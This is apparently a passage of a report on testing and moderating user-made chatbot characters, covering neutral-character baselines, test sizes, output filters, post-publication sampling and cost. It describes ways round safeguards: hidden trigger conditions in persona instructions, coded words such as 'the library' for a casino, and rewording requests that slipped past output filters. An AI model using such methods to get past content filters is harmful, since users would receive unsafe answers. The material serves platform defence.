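When a character gives a forbidden answer, the model might have given the same answer without the persona. Plain GPT-4 failed almost as many of Rodriguez and colleagues' question sets as the custom GPTs did. On the average platform that Wei and colleagues tested, about 65% of answers to their questions were unsafe, so a typical character would have only about a 0.5% chance of answering five such questions safely. If such a platform blocked every character that gave an unsafe answer, it would have almost none left to publish.

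Comparing a character with a neutral one on the same model helps show whether the character's entry or the model is responsible for bad behavior. Suppose Vic urges the tester to gamble in 9 of 20 conversations, and a neutral character called Sam never does. Vic's entry is clearly responsible. If both explain how to commit tax fraud when asked, the platform has to fix the model, because removing Vic wouldn't protect users.

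Detecting smaller differences takes more questions. If a neutral character gives unsafe answers 65% of the time, chance will typically move the result of a 50-question test by about seven points. Villains' rate of unsafe answers was more than 15 points above their platform's average. A 50-question test would often detect a difference that large, but would usually miss a five-point one. The platform can ask the neutral character thousands of questions once, then reuse the result until the model changes.

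### Conduct that a test doesn't bring out

Repeated testing makes a platform more likely to catch a violation, for the same reason that repeated attempts make a creator more likely to get past a filter. If a character breaks a rule in 5% of conversations, 59 independent test conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one violation.

More test conversations don't help if the character's behavior depends on something the tester never says. In an earlier example, visitors explained to a character that "the library" meant a casino. A tester who doesn't know the code could talk to the character about novels and never discover this. A creator can also write instructions that keep a character harmless until a visitor mentions a certain subject. A judge that reads the definition is more likely to notice such a condition and can suggest that the tester try it, so reading and testing work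 best together.

The chatbot's answers may also contain coded words. If Vic replies, "Take it all to the library," the judge has the same difficulty as a filter that reads coded entries. But a tester, unlike a filter reading a stored entry, can ask Vic what people do at the library and how much money to bring. Such questions may often reveal the meaning, since one of the eating-disorder personas that Graphika examined explained a slang term without extra prompting.

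### Filtering the output during a conversation

A platform can also check each reply as the chatbot writes it. Ablove and colleagues found that the Chinese services they studied blocked answers far less consistently than questions. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked an answer at least once, only 29 led to a block in all five runs. (Their counts for individual services add up to 32, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

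A filter that looks for certain words can work consistently and still block only some answers to the same question, because the model words its answer differently each time. Questions that reliably brought out the same sensitive name or subject were among those blocked most consistently. In a persona test, one acceptable answer to a question therefore doesn't show that the next will be acceptable.

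Another weakness is that the services sent answers to the user's computer in pieces while the model was still writing. In every service, some or all of a blocked answer arrived before the block, and users could sometimes read it briefly before an error message replaced it. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the blocked answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones. Holding back each reply until the check finishes would prevent this, but users would have to wait longer. A test before publication avoids that problem because no users are waiting for a reply.

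The researchers also got an answer to every question the output filters had blocked, by asking the model to word its replies differently. A creator could put a similar request in a persona, where it would apply to every conversation. Output filters work regardless of how the creator spelled the entry, but the chatbot's own spelling can still affect whether they catch a reply.

Some character platforms seem to have only weak output checks. Wei and colleagues found that characters not supposed to produce adult content still gave unsafe answers to an average of 46% of the questions in that category.

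### After publication

Real visitors say things that no tester thought of, so a platform should keep checking real conversations. If a character breaks a rule in 2% of its 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one violation. The judge still has to recognize it, and at CompanionGuard's error rates on real conversations, it would raise about eight false alarms in that sample and probably catch no violations. A stronger judge would help, as would comparing each character's flag rate with that of similar characters.

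Outsiders can monitor public chatbots too, but less thoroughly. Shen and colleagues recorded 28,464 conversation flows, about one for every 27 GPTs they collected. Collecting names and descriptions is much faster than holding conversations.

User reports can reveal behavior that tests and samples have missed. They would be more useful if the report button attached the relevant part of the conversation, with the user's consent. The platform could then send the same messages to the character and add them to its standard test.

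Once a platform confirms a violation, it should examine the creator's other characters. In March 2026, Futurism reported finding a Character.AI account with 24 chatbots based on real mass killers, all with the killers' names and pictures. Most of them read like fan fiction, and a reviewer might have hesitated over any one of them alone, but they are easier to judge as a group. The reporters found such chatbots through simple keyword searches, so the platform didn't need behavioral tests to find them.

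### Cost and privacy

Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 to write the questions and judge the answers for 782 GPTs, or about 1.3 cents each. They estimate that five minutes of a human moderator's time would cost about $1.25. At 1.3 cents each, testing the three million characters that Lee and Joseph collected would cost about $39,000. This excludes the computing for the chatbots' replies and covers only five single questions per GPT; longer conversations cost more. A sensible compromise is a short test for every public character, with longer tests for popular characters and those whose entry or short test result looks suspicious.

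Characters on Character.AI are public by default, but creators can make them private or unlisted, according to Kieserman and colleagues. Sampling a private character's later conversations means examining what one person said to a chatbot, possibly about illness, sex or grief. Players of AI Dungeon were angry in 2021 when they learned that moderators were reading their stories.

A test before first use is less intrusive because it needs only the stored entry and a simulated user. The platform can run it automatically and have a person review only the failures. For private characters, the platform can intervene only in cases of the most serious harm, then run the full test if the creator later makes the character public. An unlisted character should probably get the public test from the start, since its creator may share it with any number of people.
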